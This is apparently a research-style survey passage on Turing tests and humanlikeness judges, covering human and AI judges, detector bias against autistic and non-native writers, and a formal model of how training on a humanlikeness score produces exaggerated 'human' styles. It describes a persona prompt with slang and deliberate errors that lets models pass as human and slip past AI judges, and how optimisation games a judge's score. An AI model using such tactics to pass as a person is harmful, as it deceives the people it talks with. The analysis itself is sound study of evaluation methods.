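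People's ideas about errors have since changed, or at least depend on the setting. In these profiles, grammatical errors made judges slightly more likely to answer "AI", although some judges said that only a person would make such mistakes. By the time of Jones and Bergen's live tests, chatbots had become known for perfect spelling, and judges often cited typing errors as a reason to think a witness was human. A reward model fitted to the older verdicts would have discouraged errors, but fitting it to the newer ones might well encourage them.

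### A parallel in faces

People also judge some artificial faces to be human more often than real ones. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, showed 124 people photographs of White faces, half of them real and half made by the image generator StyleGAN2. They judged the artificial faces human 65.9% of the time and the real ones 51.1%. Their sensitivity score (d′) was −0.49, which means they could tell the two kinds apart but tended to mislabel them.

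Another 610 people rated the faces on 14 qualities without knowing that any were artificial. They rated the artificial faces as better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable, all qualities that judges in the first experiment had taken as signs of a real person. A classifier that used the ratings correctly could identify 94% of the faces as real or artificial.

StyleGAN2 produced this effect without any training on people's verdicts. Miller and colleagues attribute it to image generators favouring the most common features of their training pictures, and to people finding average-looking faces more believable. So a machine can overshoot by being too typical, as well as by exaggerating the differences between people and machines. The effect also depended on whose faces the generator was mostly trained on. About 69% of its training pictures showed White people, and when Miller and colleagues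 reanalysed an earlier experiment, they found no overshoot for faces of other races.

Participants who misjudged more of the artificial faces also tended to be more confident about them. Giving more weight to judges' confident verdicts could therefore make a score less accurate.

### People taken for machines

When a judge has to pick the human from a pair, choosing the machine also means classifying a person as a machine. Judges have mistaken people for machines since the first public Turing tests. The Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike chatbots, began in Boston in 1991 with ten judges, six programs and two hidden people, each assigned to talk about one chosen subject. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), written by one of the contest's referees, describes the result. Three judges classified Cynthia Clay, one of the hidden people, as a computer after she talked about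 Shakespeare, at least one of them because no human would know that much about him.

The programs were primitive, and on average the judges still ranked both people above all six of them. The other hidden person, who talked about women's clothing, ranked as the most human. The winning program's subject was "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a person. Shieber attributes its success to the choice of subject, because nonsensical replies can pass for whimsy.

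In *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction* (2005), Shah and Henry used the term "confederate effect" for mistaking a person for a machine. The Loebner contest used "confederate" to mean a hidden human. At the 2003 contest, nine judges scored each hidden person and program from 1 (definitely a machine) to 5 (definitely a human). The two people averaged 3.87 and 3.67, higher than any program but below 4, which meant "probably a human".

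Shah and Henry gave transcripts from that contest to 46 children and 53 students, one transcript each. They chose conversations that the original judges had got wrong, so their results show how often other people shared a mistake, not how common such mistakes are. In one conversation, 19 of 31 readers agreed with the judge that the person was a machine. In another, only 4 of 25 agreed, and three of those four were 11-year-old boys, one of whom explained that the person "knows a lot". However, 19 of those 25 readers decided that the judge was a machine.

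The test setting may explain some of these errors. Shah and Henry suggest that boredom, tiredness and the artificial situation make people write in a constrained, more machine-like way. If so, the judge is reading the text reasonably, but the text is not typical of how the person writes. *Human misidentification in Turing tests* analyses transcripts from a later event, held in 2012 at Bletchley Park in England, where judges again mistook hidden people for machines.

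### Whether the test rewards being normal

Clay's case suggests that judges penalise people for being exceptional. In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) develops this idea into a general argument. He argues that Turing was interested in the ordinary intelligence of most people, including their mistakes. The test averages the verdicts of many judges, each reporting what seems normal to them, so it identifies normal human behaviour. That is narrower than human behaviour, since people can be unusual without being any less human.

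Kabbach adds that the people in a Turing test know they have to seem human, so they may behave as they think a normal person should rather than as they usually do. If so, the test measures an ideal of normality that neither the people nor the machines necessarily meet outside the test. The verdicts also make sense only if judges and witnesses roughly share an idea of what is normal, which no test can guarantee when the conversation is open-ended.

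Kabbach thought that models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass the Turing test, because their makers want correct and exceptional answers and nobody needs a machine that makes mistakes. GPT-4.5 has since passed, but only with a persona that made it less correct, which fits Kabbach's reasoning. Kabbach allowed that developers could build a model to make ordinary mistakes, and expected the hard part to be finding out which mistakes are ordinary. About a page of instructions was enough to convince judges, though the model may not have made the errors people really make.

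The argument needs to distinguish what is statistically typical from what a judge expects, because "normal" can mean either. An exact copy of the human witnesses would be judged human only as often as they are. If an AI is judged human more often than the witnesses, that is evidence that judges reward their own idea of normality, and that this idea differs from the real average.

Judges can accept odd behavior as human if they have a human explanation ready for it. Shieber recalls PARRY, a 1970s program that imitated a patient with paranoia. Psychiatrists who read its conversations alongside those of real patients could not tell them apart, because they expect evasive and irrelevant answers from a paranoid patient. Whimsy gave judges a similar explanation for the Loebner winner's odd answers. Clay's fluency on Shakespeare also seemed odd, but it made judges think of a database rather than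 a person.

Limiting judges to "human" or "machine" makes this worse, because a judge who notices something unusual about a person can record it only by answering "machine". Shah (2006) asked what Loebner judges would have said if their options had included a "normal adult", an adult with a linguistic impairment and a child.

### Non-native and autistic writers

If judges reward a narrow idea of normal writing, they may misjudge some groups more than others. The obvious candidates are people writing in a second language, whose English may be more formal or simpler than a native speaker's, and autistic people, whose language clinicians describe with words such as "formal", "repetitive" and "pedantic", which many people also use to describe chatbots.

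The evidence for such a bias comes mainly from tests of detection software. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. To rule out length as the cause of the gap, they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, and the figures were then 1.7% and 1.2%.

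The difference is statistically reliable but small, about four or five posts in a thousand. Chambers and Kelley had to infer who was autistic from the forum, which probably put some people in the wrong group and may have hidden a larger gap. They also found no simple explanation in the writing. Detectors tend to flag predictable text, but the posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others.

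Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues in which several detectors were more likely to flag essays by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that its product showed a significant difference only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. These results are relevant to any training scheme that uses a detector as the judge. They do not show that people make the same errors, though Chambers and Kelley mention an autistic student and an autistic professor whom others wrongly accused of using AI.

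In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) tested human judges by varying the supposed writer. Participants read press releases shown with a freelancer's name and photograph and rated how likely it was that AI had written them. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers had edited half of them to sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and replacing common words with rare ones.

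Participants suspected AI in 42.2% of texts under men's names and 35.3% of those under women's. The gap appeared mainly in texts edited to sound like AI. Suspicion did not differ significantly between Black and White men. Men with East Asian names and photographs drew more suspicion than White men (42.0% against 35.1%), but this difference was no longer significant after controlling for writing style. In that experiment and the one on race, writing style had a much clearer effect than the writer's identity.

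That is mildly reassuring about prejudice against names and faces, but less so for people whose own style resembles a chatbot's, because participants reacted to style. Suspicion can also hurt a freelancer's chances of being hired. Participants rated their willingness to hire the freelancer at 70 to 80 out of 100 when they felt sure that a text was human, and at about 40 when they strongly suspected AI. Some of that gap may exist because readers suspected AI when they already disliked the text.

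The choice of judges can introduce a related bias. Zhao and colleagues recruited only native English speakers with no reported dyslexia or psychiatric history. Miller and colleagues accepted only White residents of the United States who reported no autism or attention deficit disorder. Researchers have good reasons to make their samples uniform, but a reward model fitted to such a group's judgments would learn what that group finds human, and people outside the group may disagree.

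### Judges who know chatbots well

Judges' ideas about AI are partly right, however, and people seem able to improve them. Nonsense and repetition did indicate AI in Jakesch and colleagues' profiles, as did length in GPT-4's answers. In Zhao and colleagues' study, people who used chatbots at least a few times a week also seem to have kept up with the change. They were better at identifying GPT-5's answer than people who used chatbots less. They no longer relied on length, and they correctly gave weight to punctuation and typing errors.

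*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of accusations in Amazon reviews, cites work in which people who used language models every day for writing identified AI non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to specific clues. Short training seems to be a poor substitute for this experience. In another study it cites, training raised people's accuracy at recognising GPT-3 text only to about 55%.

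Two experiments give reason to doubt that experienced judges would solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues asked for the person's answer instead of the AI's, frequent users did no better than anyone else. They had apparently learned how chatbots write, but not how varied people are. The models in that experiment also wrote in their usual style, and a persona prompt can remove the habits that regular users have learned to spot. In Jones and Bergen's three-party games, where the strongest models played a character, frequent chatbot users were no more accurate than other judges.

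Even an accurate cue leads judges to misjudge some people. In the GPT-5 pairs, typing errors were a sign of a person, and a judge who used them would have been right more often. But if the machine had been told to make mistakes, the same judge would tend to pick it as the human over a person who had checked their spelling.

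## AI models as judges of who is human

Most of the judges so far have been people, but training needs more verdicts than people can easily supply. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write replies that could pass for a particular user's. For each training example, the model wrote four replies, and a second model compared each one with the user's real reply. Training went through the examples three times, so each example required 12 verdicts. A hypothetical training set of 5,000 examples would require 60,000. To check the finished models, the researchers collected 3,600 verdicts from people.

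People also cost far more than models. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt, reprinted in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gives the pay for Prolific workers as $13.75 for eight games. Each game occupied two workers, so a verdict cost about $3.40, and 60,000 verdicts would cost over $200,000. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of verdicts from GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, at $27 per 1,000 documents, or about $1,600 for 60,000. Developers use model judges for routine testing for the same reason. According to *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), people cannot keep pace with the number of tests.

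Whether an AI judge is good depends on what the developer needs it for. A company selling a companion chatbot wants a judge whose verdicts match its customers' verdicts, including the mistaken ones. A company building simulated customers needs a judge that detects differences between simulated and real customers, even those most people would miss.

### GPT-4 and GPT-4o as judges

The first AI judges were inaccurate, and their verdicts differed from people's. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had people (a "displaced" test) and AI models (an inverted, or reverse, test) read transcripts of finished Turing tests and judge whether each witness was a human or an AI. Neither the people nor the models could ask questions.

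GPT-4 correctly judged whether a witness was human or AI only 36.4% of the time. It judged real people to be human in 34.8% of cases and the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 70.9%. Human readers also judged that witness human more often than real people, but the gap was smaller, at 78% to 58.2%. If a developer had used GPT-4's verdicts as a reward, real people's replies would have received, on average, about half as much reward as that witness's.

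GPT-4's accuracy rose to 58%, above the human readers' 48.6%, when it read the transcripts in series instead of one at a time. Two early statistical detectors, which measure how predictable the words are, reached 62% and 69%.

In *Judging the Judges*, published a year later, Rathi and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which had the opposite bias. It answered "human" for 81% of transcripts, correctly identifying 92% of the people but only 25% of the machines. Its overall accuracy of 49% understates its ability a little, because almost two-thirds of the games had a machine witness. With equal numbers of people and machines, GPT-4o would have been right about 58% of the time, and the human readers about 63%.

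A judge's general tendency to rate answers as human need not do much harm, because training compares the scores of different answers. It matters more whether the judge scores people above machines. GPT-4o judged the slangy, error-prone persona to be human 95% of the time, slightly more often than it did real people. The gap was wider among the human readers, who judged the persona to be human 84% of the time and real people 73% of the time.

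GPT-4o also failed Watt's criterion that a machine judge should err where people err. Rathi and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Human readers scored 0.54 with one another and 0.43 with the people who had held the conversations, while GPT-4o scored 0.20 with those same people. In its explanations, GPT-4o cited politeness and perfect grammar as signs of AI much more often than people did, and an informal tone or humour as signs of a human. If those explanations are accurate, it relied more on a familiar stereotype of humans than people did.

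In the later experiment, human readers were right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the people who had asked the questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is encouraging for training, where an AI judge usually only reads what the model wrote. The 2024 experiment found a gap of 16 points, but it recruited readers and questioners from different populations, while the later experiment recruited both from the same one.

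### How a persona affects newer judges

*Inverse Turing Bench* shows how much AI judges have improved. It uses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, and the AI judge has to pick the human in each pair. The judge is told to ignore the questioner's messages and gets no examples to learn from.

Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified the human 77.9% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 75.9% of the time. The people who had played these games were right 54.6% of the time, although they had chosen the questions. GPT-4 scored 48% on the same pairs and GPT-3.5 scored 40%, so the newer models' higher scores are not simply the result of an easier test.

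Some fairly recent models were still poor judges. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that a developer might choose for 60,000 verdicts, did no better than guessing. Extra reasoning hardly helped Opus 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 63% to 58% at its highest reasoning setting. But in Wang and colleagues' study, Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat human judges in most conditions.

The persona prompt had a large effect on the best judges' results, which their overall figures don't show. In 271 of the pairs, the machine was GPT-4.5 or LLaMa playing the introverted 19-year-old, while in the other 286 it had no persona. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge picked the person.

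| Judge | Machine without persona | Machine with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| People who played the games | 68.5% | 39.9% |

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always recognised machines that had no persona. When the machines used the persona, both models did only slightly better than guessing, and people did worse than guessing. The comparison is imperfect because ELIZA and GPT-4o appeared only without a persona, but this explains little of the drop for Opus 4.6. It recognised ELIZA every time, and leaving out the ELIZA games lowers its recognition rate for machines without the persona only from 95.8% to 94.7%.

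With Opus 4.6 as the judge, machines win 4% of the time without the persona and 41% with it. With human judges, the persona raises the machines' win rate from 31% to 60%. So Opus 4.6 does not, on average, judge machines with the persona to be more human than people, and it is the safer judge on that measure.

But reinforcement learning rewards improvement, and the persona helps the machine more with Opus 4.6 than with people. Converting the probabilities of being preferred back into score differences gives a gain of about 2.8 points with Opus 4.6 and about 1.2 points with human judges. A developer who replaced people with this more accurate judge would therefore reward a plain-spoken model even more for starting to write like an introverted teenager.

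### What a statistical detector picks up

GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI text, was right in 89.4% of pairs when it saw only the witnesses' messages. Its accuracy was about the same with and without the persona.

Detectors of this kind treat predictable text as a sign of AI writing, because a model mostly chooses words to which it assigns a high probability, while people more often choose words to which it assigns a low one. *Inverse Turing Bench* contrasts this with the "semantic" approach of judges such as Opus 4.6, which assess tone, coherence and plausibility.

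The persona prompt mostly changes things a reader would notice. It included instructions to never end a sentence with a full stop, leave out apostrophes, keep most replies under five words, and use slang like "fr" (for real) and "ngl" (not gonna lie), though not in every other word. These instructions make words like "ngl" more likely, but the model still picks from the words that are likely for its character, an internet-loving 19-year-old. The prompt may also leave its own traces, because a model told never to use a full stop will almost never use one, whereas real students probably vary.

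GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same even though judges rated the messages as much more humanlike with the persona. This suggests that the persona changed what judges notice more than it changed the statistical traces of machine writing. The persona may still have brought the messages closer to human writing, because a detector can succeed as long as some reliable difference remains.

Other detectors did much worse on the same conversations. DetectGPT, a free detector, makes small changes to a text and checks whether a language model rates the altered version as less likely. This is usually the case when a model wrote the original. DetectGPT was right in only 46% of pairs, perhaps because it relied on a very small language model and the messages were so short. A classifier trained on labelled pairs, based only on how often the witnesses used each word, was right in 47%. A small neural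 network that read the words in context reached 78% after similar training, so the conversations did contain signs of which witness was the AI, but not in word frequencies alone.

GPTZero also did poorly against ELIZA, picking the person in only 59% of games, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time. ELIZA builds its replies from hand-written templates, so its text lacks the traces of a language model that GPTZero detects. A machine that worked differently from a language model could therefore get past GPTZero even if it fooled no other judge.

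AI text can also be harder to detect when the model imitates a real author. Epoch AI, a research group, tested detectors in 2026 on passages of about 500 words. One detector, GPTZero, flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI and missed 1% of the AI passages written from a basic prompt. When the models had read five pieces by a real author and imitated that author's style, it missed 11%, and 24% in scientific writing. Real examples may give a model more of an author's habits than a list of instructions can. A test of one persona prompt is also limited evidence that detectors resist personas in general.

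GPTZero's 89.4% accuracy comes from comparing two witnesses and choosing the one it scored as more likely human. When it labelled the conversations one at a time, its accuracy was 77.4%. A developer who uses a detector as a training reward will get better verdicts from it if they have real human replies to compare with the model's.

GPTZero beat every other judge without any model of what people think or feel, so it is doubtful that a reverse Turing test measures understanding of other minds. Opus 4.6 would fail Watt's original test because it caught machines that human judges missed.

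### Judges of speech

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, extended the test to speech, where both people and AI judges behaved differently. They recorded 28 people talking to nine voice systems, such as the spoken version of GPT-4o, and played short dialogues to 397 listeners. Listeners judged the people to be human in 87% of English dialogues and 70% of Chinese ones. The rates for the nine systems ranged from 7% to 31%.

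None of these systems came near parity, even though the researchers asked them to play a role or sound more human in some dialogues. The listeners' ratings suggest that the systems fell short because their rhythm was too regular, their emotions were flat, and they agreed and apologised too much, although they were nearly as coherent as people and remembered what had been said. Written chat hides the regular rhythm and flat emotions, which may partly explain why a persona works so well there.

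Li and colleagues then asked nine AI models that accept audio to judge the recordings. On average, the models were right 45% of the time, against 73% for people. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%. Two-thirds of the test recordings contained a machine voice, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have scored 67%, higher than any of the models.

Most of the errors came from strong biases, which differed between models. GPT-4o's audio version correctly identified 96% of the human recordings but 27% of the voice systems. SeaLLMs-Audio had the opposite bias, correctly identifying 85% of the voice systems and 11% of the people. Combining judges with opposite biases could help. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental coach, cites work in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human ratings better than one large judge.

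A panel of models would not correct a mistake that most of its members make. Li and colleagues also included 144 recordings in which speech software read out written dialogues, with background noise added. People recognised 64% of these as artificial. GPT-4o's audio version recognised one of the 144, and seven of the nine models mistook most of them for people. A majority vote would probably have made the same mistake, and a voice system trained on that vote could score highly just by sounding like the speech software.

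These audio judges are from 2025 or earlier, and training can greatly improve such a judge. Li and colleagues first trained one of the nine, Qwen2.5-Omni, to predict listeners' ratings of 18 features, including stress, filler words and excessive agreement. A simple classifier then used the predicted ratings to decide between human and machine. Accuracy rose from 42% to 96%. The judge recognised 93% of the recordings made with speech software, although its training had included none. Training the same model directly on the human and machine labels raised its accuracy only to 57%. Training the judge to rate specific features seems to have helped more than training it directly on the labels, at least with about a thousand recordings.

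### Whether newer judges have simply seen more machine writing

The strongest judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* were released after the machines they judged. Their training data may have included text by those machines, including GPT-4.5, so they could have recognised writing they already knew. *Inverse Turing Bench* raises this possibility. A developer's judge would lack any such advantage during training, because it has never seen the output of the model being trained, which changes as training goes on.

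Results from later models suggest that good judges can recognise machine writing they have not seen before. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models single documents, such as student essays, news articles and stories, and asked whether a person or an AI had written each one. Accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. On a larger set, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, as many as the specialised detector Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents.

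To check whether the models had memorised public test data, the researchers tested them on 200 stories that people or models had written after the judges' training data ended. Accuracy was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction. The researchers also asked models to name the company behind an AI-written text. Claude Opus 5.5 was right for 98% of texts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and did about as well on texts by two models released after it. Companies' newer models evidently still write enough like their older ones for a judge to recognise the company.

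Exposure does matter for finer distinctions, such as which model wrote a text. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. In *AI Has an Eye for AI*, n8programs argues that models became decent detectors because they had seen machine writing in their training data or in the prompt, not because they became more intelligent. Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between accuracy and a model's general ability. The two explanations are hard to separate, because newer models are more capable and have probably also read more machine writing.

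Familiarity can also make a judge worse. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports that models grading the quality of answers favour their own, and that later work linked this preference to how familiar the text is to them. In a humanlikeness test, a model could judge a familiar style to be natural and therefore human, or recognise it as a machine's. GPT-4o usually judged its own slangy persona to be human, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiment GPT-5 easily picked out its own answers.

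As with GPT-5 in that experiment, newer judges' explanations do not always give the real reasons for their verdicts. About one in ten of Opus 5.5's explanations for human-written texts cited a date in the text as evidence that it was older than language models. But when Desai and colleagues replaced every year in 190 dated documents with 2026, at most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when it was asked the same question twice.

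Desai and colleagues did not test chat by a model playing a character. Their documents average about 750 words, while most of the persona's replies have fewer than five. Short messages alone may not be a serious obstacle, since Opus 4.6 was already right about 95% of the time on chats with a language model given a plain prompt. The persona lowered its accuracy to 59%, and high accuracy on essays and news articles is weak evidence that the newest models would correctly identify the persona as AI.

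## What an optimiser does with a humanlikeness score

A more accurate judge would not necessarily stop a model from exaggerating human traits. Even a judge with exact data on how often people and AI systems write each kind of reply would give its highest score to the kind that best distinguishes people from AI. A model trained only to maximise the score would write that kind of reply every time, even if people rarely write it.

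Economists have described a similar pattern in people's beliefs about groups. Their formula for a stereotype has the same form as a standard result about how training changes a language model. Together, they show when a humanlikeness score should make a model more like people and when it should produce a caricature.

### Stereotypes as exaggerated differences

*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Florida, which is known for its elderly residents. Only about 17% of Floridians are over 65, and far more are between 19 and 44. But over-65s are the age group whose share of Florida's population is highest relative to its share in the rest of the United States. Similarly, people think of the Irish as red-haired, although only about 10% are, because red hair is even rarer elsewhere.

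Bordalo and colleagues call a trait representative of a group when it is more frequent there than in a comparison group. They measure this with a ratio:

representativeness = frequency in the group / frequency in the comparison group

Following the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, they assume that representative traits come to mind most easily, so people overestimate how common they are. In one version of the model, the believed frequency of a trait is proportional to

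true frequency × (representativeness)^θ

with the results scaled to add up to 100%. The number θ (theta) sets the amount of exaggeration. At θ = 0 the beliefs are accurate, and as θ grows they concentrate on the most representative trait.

A stereotype of this kind exaggerates a real difference, and which difference it exaggerates depends on the comparison group. In a laboratory experiment, Bordalo and colleagues showed people a group of everyday objects beside a comparison group. When they changed only the comparison group, people's estimates for the original group shifted towards whatever now set it apart. In a Turing test the comparison group is AI, so rudeness suggests a human only to a judge who expects machines to be polite.

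People exaggerate only some differences between groups. In the research that Bordalo and colleagues review, beliefs about race and gender were often roughly accurate, while beliefs about age and politics were more often exaggerated. Judges may therefore not all have a caricature of humanity in mind, and the next example does not depend on their having one.

### A judge with accurate beliefs

Suppose every reply in a chat is plain, slangy or formal, and that people and an untrained AI write each kind with the frequencies below. The figures are invented for illustration.

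| Type of reply | People (h) | AI (a) | Ratio h/a | Score s = log(h/a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55% | 40% | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| Slangy | 15% | 2% | 7.5 | 2.01 |
| Formal | 30% | 58% | 0.5 | −0.66 |

The judge scores each reply by the logarithm of Bordalo and colleagues' ratio, with people as the group and AI as the comparison. This score, s, is a natural choice because it is the logarithm of the odds that a person wrote the reply, if half of all replies come from people and half from the AI. The corresponding probability is h/(h + a), which is 88% for a slangy reply. A good enough classifier trained on equal numbers of human and AI replies would learn the same score. The score also fits the standard formula for preference pairs. When one reply is human and the other is the AI's, the formula converts the difference in their scores into the correct probability that each is the human one.

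People's replies score 0.28 on average. A model that is always slangy scores 2.01, the maximum. If the judge compares it with a person and picks the higher-scoring reply, the model wins 92.5% of the time (85% plus half of 15%, as in the earlier "hbu" example). A more cautious judge, who picks each reply with the probability that it is human, would still choose the model 82% of the time.

This judge is right about how people and the original AI write. But its score compares people with the original AI, and the trained model no longer writes like the original. Slang was good evidence of a human only while the AI rarely used it.

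Showing the judge more replies would not help by itself. If the judge treats the replies as independent and adds up their scores, ten slangy replies in a row are even stronger evidence of a human than one, because few people write like that but the original AI almost never would. To benefit from the extra replies, the judge would also have to consider a third possibility, an AI that has learned to use slang all the time.

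### Why an exact copy of people wins half the time

A model that wrote all three types exactly as often as people do would have a win rate of 50%, whatever the judge believed. The two witnesses' replies would come from the same distribution, so the judge would pick the model as often as the person. This holds even if the judge always picks the witness on the left, as long as the test assigns sides at random.

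A model can therefore usually outscore an exact copy of people. If a judge prefers some types of reply to others, a model that always writes the judge's favourite never loses to the person, and it wins whenever the person writes something else. An exact copy is the best strategy only against a judge with no preference.

However, a model can win half its comparisons without resembling people. In the example, a model that was slangy 45% of the time and formal 55% of the time would do so, yet it would never write a plain reply, the most common type of human reply. A developer who stopped training at a 50% win rate could end up with that model.

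### The pull towards the original model

As in ordinary preference training, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so training maximises

average score − β × KL(p, a)

Here p is the trained model's distribution of replies and a is the original model's. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p/a) over the replies the trained model writes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. β (beta) sets how strongly training penalises this divergence.

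At the best compromise, s − β log(p/a) must be the same for every type of reply. If it were higher for slangy replies than for plain ones, the model could improve its total by writing slightly more slang. Solving for p gives

p = a × e^(s/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the frequencies add up to 100%. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), this formula has long been familiar in physics and control theory, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

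With the accurate judge's score, e^s is h/a. At β = 1 the formula becomes a × h/a, which is h, so the model writes exactly as people do. The table shows the results at other strengths. The win rates assume a judge who always picks the higher-scoring reply.

| Strength of the pull | Plain | Slangy | Formal | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 2% | 58% | 34% |
| β = 2 | 50% | 6% | 44% | 41% |
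| β = 1 (same as people) | 55% | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| β = 0.5 | 37% | 55% | 8% | 74% |
| β = 0.25 | 2% | 98% | under 1% | 92% |
| No pull | 0% | 100% | 0% | 92.5% |

As the pull weakens from very strong to β = 1, the score and the resemblance to people improve together. Below β = 1 the score keeps rising, but the model becomes less like people again, now differing from them in the opposite direction from where it started. At β = 0.5 the win rate happens to be close to GPT-4.5's 73%. A model can therefore win about three-quarters of its comparisons while still writing every type of reply and getting only the proportions wrong.

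*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the original model as a starting belief about what to write, and the score as evidence for revising it. On this reading, setting β to 1 counts the judge's evidence once, 0.5 counts it twice and 0.25 counts it four times, and this repeated counting causes the exaggeration even when the evidence is good.

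The formula can also be written as p ∝ h × (h/a)^(1/β − 1), where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is Bordalo and colleagues' formula for a stereotype, with θ = 1/β − 1. A model trained at β = 0.5 therefore uses slang exactly as often as someone with a stereotype of strength θ = 1 would believe people do. Weakly restrained training on accurate scores produces the stereotype even if the judge doesn't hold it.

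Some practical evidence supports the β = 1 case. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) trained a classifier to tell human passages from a language model's continuations of books and news articles. The paper proves that, with enough data and a flexible enough classifier, multiplying the language model's probabilities by e^score gives the distribution of human text. The researchers generated many continuations and sampled from them with probabilities proportional to e^score. The combined system predicted real text better than ordinary language models did, and human evaluators preferred its writing.

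The value β = 1 is special only when the score is in these units. If a developer doubles every score, β has to double too. Judges' verdicts may distort the units in a similar way. In the example, when a slangy reply and a plain one appear together, the slangy one is between five and six times as likely to be the human's. A judge who always picks the likelier reply would choose the slangy one every time, and a reward model fitted to those choices would greatly overestimate the odds. Training on that reward model would exaggerate slang even at β = 1.

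### Other ways to use the same score

Korbak and colleagues point out that maximising a score without a pull towards the original model would put all of a model's probability on the top-scoring output, even if the score were perfect. Always giving the best possible reply would still be a poor model of how people reply, because people do not all say the same thing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this pressure comes from maximising the average score, and that the pull only opposes it and needs careful tuning.

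The remedy in that paper is to divide each output's reward by the output's probability, so that the reward falls as the model becomes more likely to repeat it. The model then learns to write each output with a probability proportional to its original reward. This keeps some variety, but the mix of outputs may still not resemble what people write. In the three-type example, if the reward were the ratio h/a, the model would write slangy text 80% of the time.

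Selecting among finished replies can have a similar effect. Suppose the original AI writes sixteen replies and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Only 2% of the AI's replies are slangy, but a batch of sixteen has a 28% chance of containing at least one, so 28% of the selected replies are slangy. Nearly all the rest are plain. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the selected replies and repeats the process with the same judge, slang rises to over 99%. Picking among the sixteen in proportion to e^score, as Deng and colleagues did, would keep slang close to its human frequency.

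With a pass mark, the model exaggerates plainness instead of slang. Suppose a reply earns 1 if it is more likely human than AI and 0 otherwise. Plain and slangy replies both earn 1 and formal ones earn 0, so slang has no advantage over plain writing. If the pull towards the original model is very weak, the formula gives that model with its formal replies removed, which is 95% plain and 5% slangy. The result is still a caricature of people, who use more slang and write formal replies 30% of the time.

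Real training may not find even that solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that when a model cannot represent the ideal filtered distribution exactly, a weak pull favours models that repeatedly produce a few passing outputs. This suggests that pass-or-fail rewards do not reliably prevent a narrow style.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs

So far we have assumed that the judge's frequencies are correct. If the judge is wrong about people, training at β = 1 makes the model match the judge's beliefs about people instead of how people actually behave. For example, if the judge exaggerates as Bordalo and colleagues describe, with θ = 1, and believes that people are slangy 55% of the time, the model becomes slangy 55% of the time.

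A weak pull makes this worse. An exaggerating judge with θ = 1 counts the difference between people and AI twice. Training at β = 0.5 doubles this, so the difference counts four times and slang reaches 98%. With an accurate judge, β would have to be 0.25 for slang to reach 98%.

In principle, a developer could cancel the judge's exaggeration with a stronger pull. With this judge, β = 2 would give exactly the human frequencies. But the developer would need a sample of real replies to find out how much the judge exaggerates. A stronger pull also cannot correct for a judge who is wrong about the direction of a difference, such as one who thinks people are more formal than AI. It can only limit how far the model moves in the wrong direction.

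Mistaken beliefs about AI also cause problems. Suppose the judge is right about people but thinks that AI is slangy 1% of the time and formal 59% of the time, when the true figures are 2% and 58%. The judge then overestimates how strongly slang indicates a human, and training at β = 1 gives a model that is slangy 26% of the time. Judges who learned about AI from older systems make this kind of mistake, as did the people in Zhao and colleagues' experiment who still relied on length when judging GPT-5's answers.

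AI judges can also exaggerate what groups are like. In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 where the Democratic and Republican parties stood on issues such as public health insurance. They then compared the answers with the views that the parties' supporters gave in a national survey. The models often exaggerated the parties' positions, and did so more than people who answered the same questions.

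Warning the models about this kind of error reduced it but did not remove it. The models are fairly old, and the study concerned beliefs about political groups, not about people and machines, but it suggests that replacing human judges with AI ones could add to the exaggeration.

### Retraining the judge
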